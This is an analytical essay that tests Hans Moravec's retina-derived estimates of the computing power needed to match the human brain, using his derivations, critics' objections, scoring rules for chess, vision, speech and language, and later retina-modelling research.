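# Moravec's retina-based compute estimates tested against chess, vision, speech and language

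## What did Moravec estimate, and how did he get it from the retina?

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who worked on vision for mobile robots, first as a student at Stanford in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon. Over about three decades he published several estimates of the computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. The best known, from 1998, is 100 trillion instructions per second. He compared the retina (the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye) with computer-vision programs that do a similar job, then scaled the result up to the size of the brain. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and other machines have since reached human level in image recognition, speech recognition and language. The computing power these machines used is on record or can be estimated, so his figures can now be tested in a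 way that was mostly impossible when he published them.

Moravec measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. One hundred trillion (10^14) instructions per second is 100 million MIPS.

### Why he wanted a number

In the 1970s AI researchers mostly worked on the PDP-10, a mainframe from Digital Equipment Corporation that ran at just under 1 MIPS. Moravec used one to steer a camera-equipped vehicle around obstacles. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) reported that his program needed several minutes for each camera frame. He often had to run it on tens of frames, which took hours, to tell whether a change had helped. Ideas that would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower were impractical to try.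 He concluded that computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the things people do most naturally, like seeing and hearing.

This was not the accepted view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. McCarthy responded to a 1976 essay by Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas then current would guarantee human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, and he thought that a good enough program could produce it on the machines they already had. By Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-pixel image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that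 much computer time. McCarthy argued that if vision lacked only computing power, a slow demonstration should therefore have been possible.

McCarthy's objection is strong, because a slow computer running the same program gets the same answers as a fast one. But it overlooks the search for the program, since a researcher who waits two days for each trial can't run many. Still, McCarthy identified the limit of any estimate like Moravec's, which is that a machine of the right speed is useless without the right program, and knowing the required speed helps little in writing that program.

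### The 1998 derivation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec based his estimate on the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and roboticists had already written programs for similar operations. A human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals through three kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose million output fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals a difference in light intensity in one patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion).

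The calculation then runs as follows.

1. The retina makes a million edge or motion detections per image, one for each fibre.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so it needs 100 million instructions per image.
3. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the brain needs 100 million MIPS.

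The full calculation is 10^6 detections × 10^2 instructions × 10 images per second × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second. Here, a "retina-derived estimate" is any compute figure scaled up from the retina's 1,000 MIPS, and the "whole-brain figure" is the total for all human abilities. Moravec (1998) gave the same derivation nearly word for word in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a preview of his book *Robot*.

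The jump from retina to brain is the bold part. It assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec later defended something similar in *ripples and puddles*, where he wrote that the brain's other neurons seem to work about as diligently as those of the visual system. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he was more guarded and called the scaling "a risky extrapolation" that had to serve until something better emerged. (Whether the retina is typical enough of the brain to bear this weight is a separate problem.)

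Even the volume ratio is rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes its volume less than 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain at least 30,000 times as large. His ratio of 100,000 requires a retina of about 0.015 cubic centimetres. His later rate of 50,000 MIPS per gram of neural tissue gives 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain, which he rounded to almost 100 million. These approximations matter little as long as the estimate is read only to the nearest power of ten.

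### An estimate for efficient programs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, classed this way of estimating as the "functional method", which means finding a part of the brain whose job existing programs can roughly do, then scaling up from the computation they use. He distinguished it from the "mechanistic method", which means estimating how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance.

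Moravec made clear that his estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for simulations of individual neurons. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. A group of a thousand neurons gets 1 MIPS. The retina's 1,000 MIPS come to only 10 instructions per second for each of its 100 million neurons. That is far too few to simulate them, but enough to produce the retina's output if Moravec was right about what the retina does.

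Simulating a brain takes far more computation. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation at the level of spiking neurons would take 10^18 operations per second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and that one with detailed electrophysiology would take 10^22. Both numbers appear in *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, where published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28. Much of that spread comes from people estimating different things.

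In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Paul Hughes suggested that protein structures inside neurons might take part in the computing, in which case he thought Moravec would have to raise his estimates at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the output of the whole retina, so his estimates already included whatever its cells do internally, unless the retina produces results that no one yet suspects.

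The figure is less clearly a minimum. Moravec (1998), in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, a chart from *Robot*, rated each animal or machine by the smallest universal computer needed to mimic its behaviour. (A universal computer can run any program. Moravec noted that it may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for the task.) The retina argument, if sound, shows only that 100 million MIPS is enough given the right software, not that less would fail. As Carlsmith pointed out about all the methods he reviewed, the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way or that of current programs. A human-level machine that ran on far less than Moravec's figure would therefore be evidence against the figure as a minimum, but not against the claim that it is enough.

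### Two earlier figures

Moravec based his first estimate on the neurons in the whole brain, not on the retina. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) treats a neuron as a switch, either firing or not firing, that can change once per millisecond. It defines computing power as the binary logarithm of the number of states a system can move to next, divided by the time the move takes. With 40 billion neurons there are 2^(40 billion) possible next states, which gives the brain a computing power of 40 × 10^12 bits per second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 had at most about 10 million bits per second. Moravec put the ratio at about a million, though these figures give four million. A million machines of 1 MIPS each would execute 10^12 instructions per second, the figure he later gave for this period.

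The same essay contained an early form of the retina method. Moravec estimated that a PDP-10 would need 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to a million-pixel picture. At the machine's speed of 1 MIPS, that is about 160 instructions per pixel, not far from the 100 he used in 1998. Filtering ten such pictures per second would take 1,600 MIPS.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec based the whole estimate on this comparison. He got a billion (10^9) operations per second for the retina and, scaling by neuron count, 10 trillion (10^13) for the brain. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time, would match the retina, and ten thousand would match the brain. His brain estimate is 10,000 times his retina estimate, but by the neuron counts in the 1998 paper (100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain), the brain has only 1,000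 times as many neurons. Scaling by those counts would have given 10^12. Moravec did not explain the extra factor of ten when he retold the history in 2004.

In *Robot*, Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and his estimate rose to 10^14. Sandberg objected in the peer commentary that the two tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume. He preferred neuron counts, which made the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his own ratio implies that it was too large by that much. Moravec answered that two small neurons take the same materials and energy as one twice the size, so evolution could as easily produce either and should have maximised computing per unit of volume. One neuron with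 ten thousand synapses, the connections between neurons, might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

This seems a reasonable guess about what evolution would favour, but it is not a measurement. With Moravec's own neuron numbers, the choice between scaling by neurons and scaling by volume changes the whole-brain figure a hundredfold. He was firmer in rejecting counts of switching events, which he had used for his own estimate in the 1970s. Sandberg had also offered a rough tally of signals between columns of cells in the cortex, which came to 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's total. Moravec replied that switching events are a poor measure because the structure around them can hugely change how much end result they yield.

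| Version | Basis | Whole-brain figure | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching events in neurons | About 10^12 operations per second | In about ten years, given a large enough effort |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 (10 million MIPS) | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 (100 million MIPS) | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

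Between the two books, Moravec raised his target to ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, making it a hundred times harder to reach, but his predicted date hardly changed. He explained that the cost of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than before. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that cheap machines would have the hardware for humanlike robots in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

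### Memory

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes. He assumed that most of this memory is in the synapses, which he put at 100 trillion, and that each synapse has enough distinguishable states to store one byte.

Moravec was pleased that his memory estimate matched the figure of 100 million MIPS. Computers throughout history had kept to roughly one megabyte per MIPS, a ratio at which a machine runs through its whole memory in about a second, and brains now seemed to follow the same rule. But the match is weak evidence for the speed figure. One byte per synapse was a guess, although Sandberg found it in line with modelling experience, and one bit per synapse would cut the memory estimate eightfold. The match also disappears with the 1988 speed figure, which would give the brain ten megabytes per MIPS.

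### From MIPS to FLOP/s

Moravec's MIPS figures for recent machines were closer to test scores than to counts of instructions. He took them from benchmark suites, which are standard sets of programs for comparing the speed of different computers. In the peer commentary, he explained that he counted one point on the Spec-92 suite as 1 MIPS, one point on Spec-95 as 40 MIPS and one point on MacBench as 0.66 MIPS. These suites test calculation and memory together, and he found that their results usually agreed within a factor of two.

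Sandberg still called MIPS "a big problem" as a unit. A MIPS rating depends on the benchmark and on the processor's design, since a single instruction does more work on some processors than on others. He wrote that the unit probably works for similar programs on similar machines but may carry no useful information about very different systems. A brain and a computer are very different systems. He accepted MIPS anyway because he had nothing better, and because the uncertainty in the unit matters less when the estimates are only good to an order of magnitude.

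For neural networks, researchers count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. These are additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. The simplest conversion treats one instruction as one FLOP, so 100 million MIPS becomes 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* converted Moravec's figure this way, treating the two units as "roughly comparable". This was precise enough for estimating when the hardware would become affordable. Computing power per dollar grew tenfold in about four years, so a tenfold error in the conversion would shift the date by only about that long.

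Converting instructions to FLOPs can introduce an error of up to about tenfold in either direction. Many of the 100 instructions in an edge detector only move pixel values, so the program contains fewer FLOPs than instructions. On graphics processors, the reverse can happen because a single instruction can perform many FLOPs. A machine that reached human level at a third of Moravec's figure or three times it would be well within this error, but a thousandfold gap would be far outside it.

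In these units, Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Carlsmith listed the V100, a graphics processor, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000 in 2020, ten times the price Moravec had forecast for about 2030. Carlsmith gave more weight to mechanistic estimates than to retinal ones, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain. This is ten times Moravec's estimate, which is close agreement for estimates of this kind.

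### Running and training

Learned systems use computing power both when they run and when they are trained. Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished system uses while it does its task. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system. Carlsmith gave the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. At ten images per second, its running compute would be 10^11 FLOP/s. The training can be done at any speed. A computer at Moravec's whole-brain figure would finish it in about 28 hours, and a slower one would take longer.

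Moravec's figures all refer to the compute needed to run programs, not to train them. He expected developers to do the training on factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot. These computers would process large sets of examples and distil the results into efficient programs, which the manufacturer could copy into any number of modest machines. Each animal has to learn for itself, with the same brain it uses to act, so in a person the 10^14 operations per second have to cover learning as well. Training machines takes additional compute, which Moravec did not estimate apart from the remark about factory computers.

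## Which figures apply to single tasks, and how can they be scored?

The whole-brain figure covers everything a person can do, so comparing it with a chess machine requires a task budget, which is the part of that figure used for one ability. Moravec never drew up a list of budgets for chess, vision, speech and language. Figures for vision and grandmaster chess were in print before Deep Blue's win, but his best-known chess figure, a thirtieth of the brain, appeared only after it. Budgets for speech and language have to be derived from his scaling plus some extra assumption.

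| Ability | MIPS | FLOP/s | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human visual system | 1,000,000 | 10^12 | Stated before the event | A thousand layers of retina-like operations |
| Chess, grandmaster | 10,000 | 10^10 | Stated before Deep Blue's win, but probably after machines had reached this level | Unknown, probably existing chess machines |
| Speech recognition | About 1,000,000 | 10^12 | Derived | An assumed 1% of the 1998 whole-brain figure |
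| Language | At most 100,000,000 | 10^14 | Derived, as a ceiling only | The whole-brain figure itself |
| Chess, world champion | 3,000,000 | 3 × 10^12 | Fitted after the event | 1/30 of the 1998 whole-brain figure |

### The figures in print before Deep Blue's win

The early figures come from Zadrozny (1996). In *Natural Language Processing*, he wanted a way to predict how hard a language program would be to build, and he cited Moravec's work on vision as an example of such an analysis. He reported 1 MIPS for tracking a white line in perfect light, 10 MIPS for smart bombs and simple road navigation, and 10,000 MIPS for chess at grandmaster level. For nervous systems, he gave 1,000 MIPS for the human retina, 100,000 for a monkey's visual system, 1 million for the human visual system and 10 million for the human brain.

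Zadrozny's sources were *Mind Children* and *Caution! Robot Vehicle!*, Moravec's chapter in a 1991 volume honouring John McCarthy. Four of the seven numbers also appear in other texts by Moravec. The retina and whole-brain figures match those in *The Universal Robot*, and Moravec repeated the figures for white lines and smart bombs in 1998. Zadrozny therefore probably copied the other three correctly too.

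His report is the only evidence for the chess figure, though. Moravec discussed chess machines in *The Universal Robot* without giving their speed, and in the 1998 paper he gave 10,000 MIPS for a different task, finding three-dimensional objects in clutter. The 1991 essay suggests where the chess figure came from. Carnegie Mellon had recently produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world. The 10,000 MIPS was probably a rating of machines like these. If so, it measured the computing power that chess programs already used and was not derived from the retina.

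That makes it a poor test of the retina method, but it is still useful as a record of what Moravec thought strong chess required before Deep Blue's victory. He also thought ordinary chess required very little computing power. In the same essay, he judged the average computer of 1991 to be about as capable as people in narrow areas of reasoning, such as chess and theorem proving, but a million times less capable in perception.

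### Where the vision figure comes from

The vision figure has a clearer origin. In his 1976 essay, Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, computes as intensively as the retina. He took it to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as edge detection, to an image, so it could apply a thousand such operations to each image. At ten images per second, the visual system would perform 10,000 operations per second, each on a million-pixel image.

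A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one of them, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. At just under 1 MIPS each, those machines total somewhat more than 1,000,000 MIPS. The later retina figure gives a similar total. If the retina's single layer of edge and motion detections is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS, a thousand such layers are equivalent to 1,000,000 MIPS.

Moravec then cut his 1976 estimate to 100,000 PDP-10s, reasoning that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. McCarthy replied that the saving should be more than a factor of 16. Neither had a measurement to settle the question, and the figure Zadrozny reported seems to leave out the saving.

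Moravec may instead have reached 1,000,000 MIPS by taking a tenth of his 1988 whole-brain figure, which gives exactly that number. A chart in his 1978 version of the essay puts human vision at about a tenth of the whole brain's computing power. He later used roughly the same share in *ripples and puddles*, where he gave the brain 100 billion neurons and the visual cortex ten billion of them.

A tenth of the 1998 whole-brain figure would be 10 million MIPS. Moravec's own work therefore supports budgets for vision from 100,000 MIPS (with the saving) to 10 million (with the later scaling). The 1,000,000 in the table is in the middle of this range, but it is included because it was published before machines could match people at recognising images.

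The figure of 1,000,000 MIPS covers the whole visual system, which judges distance, follows motion and guides the hands as well as recognizing objects. A program that names objects in photographs as well as people do is therefore consistent with the figure if it needs less computing power than that, but would count against it if it needed far more.

### Working out speech and language

Moravec gave no figure for human-level speech recognition. The closest his 1998 paper comes is a description of Sphinx II, a 1992 Carnegie Mellon program that could transcribe speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. He used it to show that speech programs improve with faster hardware, and added that matching human performance would take more computing power.

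An estimate for speech can start from Moravec's assumption that every gram of brain tissue does about the same amount of computing. Hearing's share of the computing power then equals its share of the brain, which Moravec didn't state. The auditory areas of the cortex are much smaller than the visual ones, so the share should be well below a tenth, and 1% is a reasonable round number. That is 15 grams of a 1,500-gram brain. At the 50,000 MIPS per gram given in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, 15 grams provides 750,000 MIPS, or about 1,000,000.

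The speech figure is very uncertain. A share of 3% would triple it, and using the 1988 whole-brain figure would cut it tenfold. People also use their knowledge of the language to understand speech, and much of that knowledge is probably stored outside the auditory areas. If the speech figure proved accurate, that would partly be due to a lucky choice of share.

Language is harder still to score, because Moravec's method has no obvious way to measure it. His model uses pixels, frames and seconds, and Zadrozny wrote in 1996 that a similar analysis of language would need its own units. He proposed measuring a language task by the size of the smallest machine that could answer all the relevant questions about a set of sentences. By one version of this measure, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rearranged its users' sentences, scored roughly 472. That number measures the length of the program's rules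 and can't be converted into instructions per second.

In his 1991 essay, Moravec listed common-sense knowledge alongside perception as an area where average computers fell short by a factor of a million. Those computers ran at a few MIPS, which suggests a requirement of a few million MIPS, not far below his whole-brain figure at the time. This only hints at a figure for language, because common sense is a different ability and he probably meant "a million times" loosely.

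This leaves the whole-brain figure, which can only serve as a ceiling. If the best language programs needed far more than 10^14 FLOP/s to match people, that would be evidence against the estimate, since language alone would take more computation than the estimate gives for the whole brain. If they need less, the result is equally consistent with almost any estimate of the same size or larger.

### The share fitted to Deep Blue

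Moravec rated Deep Blue as equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about 1/30 of his 1998 whole-brain figure, and argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 1/30 efficiency. The journal received his paper in December 1997, seven months after the match. Moravec (1998) added in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of *Robot*, that "hardly anyone else" could manage this efficiency.

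The 1/30 share comes from dividing Deep Blue's speed by the whole-brain figure, and nothing in the retina calculation gives it. If Deep Blue had won with 300,000 MIPS, the share would have been 1/300, which would also have sounded plausible because evolution prepared people so poorly for chess. With the 1988 whole-brain figure, the actual result would have implied a share of almost a third, which wouldn't be absurd either for a man who had devoted his life to the game.

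Moravec's estimate would still have failed if beating Kasparov had taken a billion MIPS, ten times the whole-brain figure, whatever share of the brain he assigned to chess. The match therefore offers some support for the estimate as an upper limit, but hardly any for its exact size. A figure published in advance is more likely to be proved wrong, because its author can't adjust it once the result is known. Success then counts as evidence only because it is more likely if the method works than if it doesn't.

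### What counts as human level

In chess, human level can mean the level of a grandmaster or of the world champion. Players are ranked by Elo rating, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three points in four. A grandmaster typically has a rating of about 2,500, and Moravec's chart of computer chess puts the world champion's level above 2,700. The two chess figures in the table differ by a factor of 300, so a machine has to be scored against the figure for the level it reached. A machine reaches the champion's level if it wins a match against the reigning champion or has a rating at least as high as the champion's.

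A system counts as human-level on images or speech if its error rate is no higher than that of people who labelled the same pictures or transcribed the same recordings. Language has no single contest or error rate that everyone accepts, so anyone who claims human-level performance has to name the test and the people who took it.

These standards are uneven, because chess programs are judged against the best player alive and image recognition programs against whoever labelled the pictures. The retina method can't correct for this, because a champion's brain is about the same size as a beginner's and so gets the same estimate in MIPS.

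### Which compute to count

First-success compute is the compute used to run the first machine that reached human level at a task. Least known compute is the smallest amount any later program has used to reach the same level. Both matter because an amount that is enough for a task may be far more than the minimum.

The amount of compute used by the first system to succeed at a task partly reflects its developers' budget, so a well-funded project may succeed with more hardware than it needs. Moravec noted that the prestige of chess had attracted the resources of major computer companies, while most AI programs in 1997 ran on several hundred MIPS at best.

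A late success can also mislead. In the 1998 peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because these fields seemed limited by computing power. They preferred problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason for progress on those to follow hardware. If he was right, the first success at a knowledge-limited task may reflect the computers available when the knowledge arrived more than the computing the task requires. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and takes trillions of operations per second as well as vast knowledge. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether a lack of computing power or a lack of knowledge delayed a given success.

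Special-purpose chips count at the speed of the general-purpose computer that could replace them, as in Moravec's rating of Deep Blue.

### Matching human speed

A program that takes an hour to do what people do in a second can still be scored by the computing speed it would need to match them. That speed is the number of operations it uses per item multiplied by the number of items a person handles per second. Moravec reasoned this way about programs that found objects in clutter. They took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and he concluded that 10,000 MIPS would be adequate, which would cut the time to about four seconds.

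Here, a vision program must process ten images per second, Moravec's figure. A speech program must keep up with the speaker, and a language program with ordinary talk, at two or three words per second. A chess program gets the time that tournament rules allow a human player, a few minutes per move on average.

### How close is a hit?

A result within a factor of ten of Moravec's figure, in either direction, counts as a hit. A result off by a factor of ten to a hundred is a near miss, and anything further off is a miss. A narrower band would make little sense because converting instructions to FLOPs can introduce a tenfold error, and Moravec raised his whole-brain figure tenfold between 1988 and 1998. The direction of an error also matters, since only a result above the figure counts against the claim that this much computing power is enough.

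This standard is generous enough that a guess will sometimes meet it by luck. Suppose we knew beforehand only that a task needed between 1 MIPS and 100 million MIPS, a span of eight powers of ten, each equally likely. A hit covers two of the eight, so a guess near the middle of the span would succeed one time in four, and two independent guesses would both succeed one time in sixteen.

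## Is the retina a sound base for the conversion?

Moravec calculated his whole-brain figure by multiplying 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000, his estimate of how many times larger the brain is. Based on later research on the retina, the MIPS figure is probably too low and the size ratio is almost certainly too high, so the two errors partly cancel.

### What the retina computes

Moravec's estimate covers only edge and motion detection, but Carlsmith pointed out that neuroscientists have catalogued many other computations in the retina. Some ganglion cells fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which compensates for the slow response of the light-sensitive cells. When a regular series of flashes stops, some cells signal the missing flash. The retina also adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and it suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points.

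The retina can also distinguish an object's motion from motion of the whole scene. Every eye movement moves the whole image across the retina, so a simple motion detector would respond everywhere. Some ganglion cells fire only when an object moves differently from its background.

*The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) explains most of these functions with one fairly simple model. Bipolar cells, which connect the light-sensitive cells to the ganglion cells, each take a weighted sum of the recent light in a small patch and typically pass it on only if it is positive. A ganglion cell then adds up the results from many bipolar cells, and in some versions amacrine cells subtract from the total. Changing the weights turns the same circuit into an edge detector, a detector of approaching objects or a detector of object motion. Meister counted about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with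 its own settings.

Having forty types of ganglion cell doesn't multiply Moravec's estimate by forty, because he counted one detection per optic-nerve fibre, and each fibre comes from a single ganglion cell of one type. The variety raises the estimate only if the cells' signals take more than the 100 instructions he allowed for each detection. In the fovea, the small central region of sharpest vision, most fibres also come from just a few types. Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, mapped the cells and connections in a patch of human fovea and found that three pathways accounted for over 95% of its ganglion cells. More than 20 types known from the outer retina seemed to be missing.

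Two of Moravec's simplifications, the image size and the frame rate, matter more. His robot programs worked on images of a million pixels, while the retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. At ten images per second, 1,000 MIPS allows one instruction per cell per image, barely enough to read the cell's signal. In bright light, when only the roughly five million cones matter, it allows about 20 instructions per cone. Ten images per second also seems low. As Carlsmith noted, Moravec acknowledged in *Mind Children* that people can see flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second.

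One way to allow for all this is to count synapses instead of detections. Carlsmith cited a 2010 estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second. With about a billion synapses, the retina needs roughly 10^10 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure. Assuming one multiplication and one addition per synapse, 100 times a second, gives 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Both estimates are crude, but they include the less familiar functions, because those functions use the same synapses.

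### Networks that predict retinal firing

Carlsmith scaled Moravec's retina figure up to the whole brain in several ways and got 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s. When he started instead from neural networks trained to predict when ganglion cells fire, he got 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

One of the two networks Carlsmith used is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at many positions in an image. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained it on recordings from salamander retinas. Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist who worked on it, gave Carlsmith a layer-by-layer count, which Open Philanthropy published in *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020).

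The network takes in 40 frames of 50 × 50 pixels, covering the last 0.4 seconds. Its first layer applies eight filters, each at 36 × 36 positions. At each position, a filter multiplies 15 × 15 pixels in each of the 40 frames by learned weights and adds up the results, which takes 18,000 FLOPs. The second layer filters the output of the first, and the third combines the results into a predicted firing rate for one ganglion cell. Each prediction takes 197 million FLOPs, 95% of them in the first layer. At 100 predictions per second, that comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

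Extra ganglion cells add little compute because they share the first two layers. Predicting 2,500 cells raises the total only to 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Carlsmith multiplied this per-cell figure by a million ganglion cells and got 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina, ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

Much of that gap comes from how the network handles time. It updates 100 times a second instead of ten, and each update filters all 40 frames again, 39 of which were also in the previous update. Together these choices multiply the compute by 400. A program that updated a few running totals with each new frame could probably avoid most of the repeated work. One first-layer filter applied to a single frame would take only 450 FLOPs, not far from Moravec's 100 instructions. The remaining difference comes mainly from using several filters for each output.

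Batty and colleagues (2017) trained the other network Carlsmith used on recordings from primates. It is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. It needs only about 10^5 FLOPs per step, but it runs about 1,200 steps per second. Carlsmith was unsure how many ganglion cells could share one network, so he assigned one to each cell and got 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

That would be enough to simulate the electrical behaviour of every neuron in the retina. The standard equations for this, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, take about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron according to a figure Carlsmith used elsewhere, or about 10^14 FLOP/s for 100 million neurons. A program that only has to reproduce the retina's output should need much less.

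Baccus agreed, telling Open Philanthropy that a fairly small network would probably be enough, with about one simple unit per cell, or perhaps one for every two or three. He saw no need to simulate ion channels or the branches of individual neurons, and he expected adding some of the retina's known nonlinear mechanisms to simplify his networks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister similarly said that very compact neuron models had predicted retinal output well, and that even one model per cell was probably more than necessary.

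Neither of them claimed to have finished modelling the retina. Baccus estimated that his network's responses correlated with the retina's 85 to 90% as strongly as the retina's own responses correlated with each other on repeated trials. But his group had hardly tested the network in dim light and hadn't checked whether it reproduced correlations between cells. He also warned that a model could miss a tiger hiding in the bushes and lose very little accuracy on average. A complete model might therefore need more computation than the current networks in some respects, even if it wastes less in others.

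Carlsmith treated his network-based estimates as only weak evidence for a higher brain figure. He doubted that the extra functions could raise Moravec's compute estimate by four or five orders of magnitude if the estimates for edge and motion detection were right. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's robot-vision numbers to be accurate. Carlsmith also noted that a network that names objects in much larger colour images needs only about half as much computation as the salamander network.

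Newer work hasn't settled how small a good model can be. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, concluded that predicting responses to natural films seems to require a network with at least three layers. Deep networks have been the most successful type so far, but other models sometimes predict equally well. Deep networks are so flexible that very different settings can give the same predictions. One such network reproduced the retina's response to a missing flash, and researchers used it to attribute that response to a mix of bipolar cells. Later work traced the timing of the response to an amacrine cell whose synapses weaken with use. A network can thus predict the right output with the wrong mechanism, so its size is a poor guide to how much computation the retina's job requires.

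Virgili and Marre hoped that maps of real connections would help constrain these models. *Eyewire II*, a 2026 dataset, provides such a map for about a square millimetre of mouse retina, along with the light responses of almost 400 cells. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) tries a different kind of model, using the salamander data to train networks that learn how a system's state changes from moment to moment.

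More detailed models exist, but for a different purpose. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) fits Hodgkin–Huxley models to 198 macaque ganglion cells to predict which patterns of electrical stimulation make them fire. Such predictions matter for retinal implants. Meister told Open Philanthropy that implants had failed because electrodes can't address individual nerve fibres properly, not because the computation was too hard.

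### How much larger is the brain?

Moravec described the retina as "less than a centimeter square", but its area is about eleven square centimetres (1,094 square millimetres), according to Kolb's *Facts and Figures concerning the human retina*. Moravec's figure of half a millimetre for its thickness was probably too high. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives 80 to 320 micrometres, although the review article *Retinal Organoids and Retinal Prostheses* also gives about half a millimetre.

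Kolb's figure for the retina's area, multiplied by the range of thicknesses in BioNumbers, gives a volume of 0.09 to 0.35 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is then 4,000 to 17,000 times as large as the retina, not 100,000 times. With 1,000 MIPS for the retina, the whole-brain figure falls to about 10^13 instructions per second, the same as Moravec's 1988 figure.

Moravec later compared the brain with only part of the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he described its edge- and motion-detecting circuitry, without the light detectors, as a patch a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes another version, in which this circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain is 75,000 times as heavy. Leaving out the light detectors is reasonable, since they mainly turn light into signals. But 0.02 grams of tissue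 spread over the whole retina would form a layer only about 18 micrometres thick. According to Meister, the layer where bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells connect is about 40 micrometres thick in a mouse, even without the cell bodies. If the circuitry were a tenth of a millimetre thick across the whole retina, it would weigh about 0.11 grams, and the brain would be roughly 14,000 times as heavy.

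Neuron counts give a still smaller ratio. *Mitochondrial Retinopathies* lists about 100 million rods and 3 million cones per retina, and BioNumbers gives up to 125 million rods. With the 10 million or so other cells that Baccus mentioned, the total is between 110 and 140 million. Carlsmith put the cerebellum at 69 billion neurons, about 80% of the brain's total, which implies about 86 billion in all. The brain thus has only 600 to 800 times as many neurons as the retina.

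The cerebellum also shows the problem with scaling by neuron count. It has most of the brain's neurons but only about a tenth of its mass, because its neurons are mostly tiny, so this method would give it four-fifths of the brain's computing power. Yet Carlsmith cited reports of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence was only mildly affected, if at all. This supports Moravec's view that tissue volume is a better guide than the number of cells.

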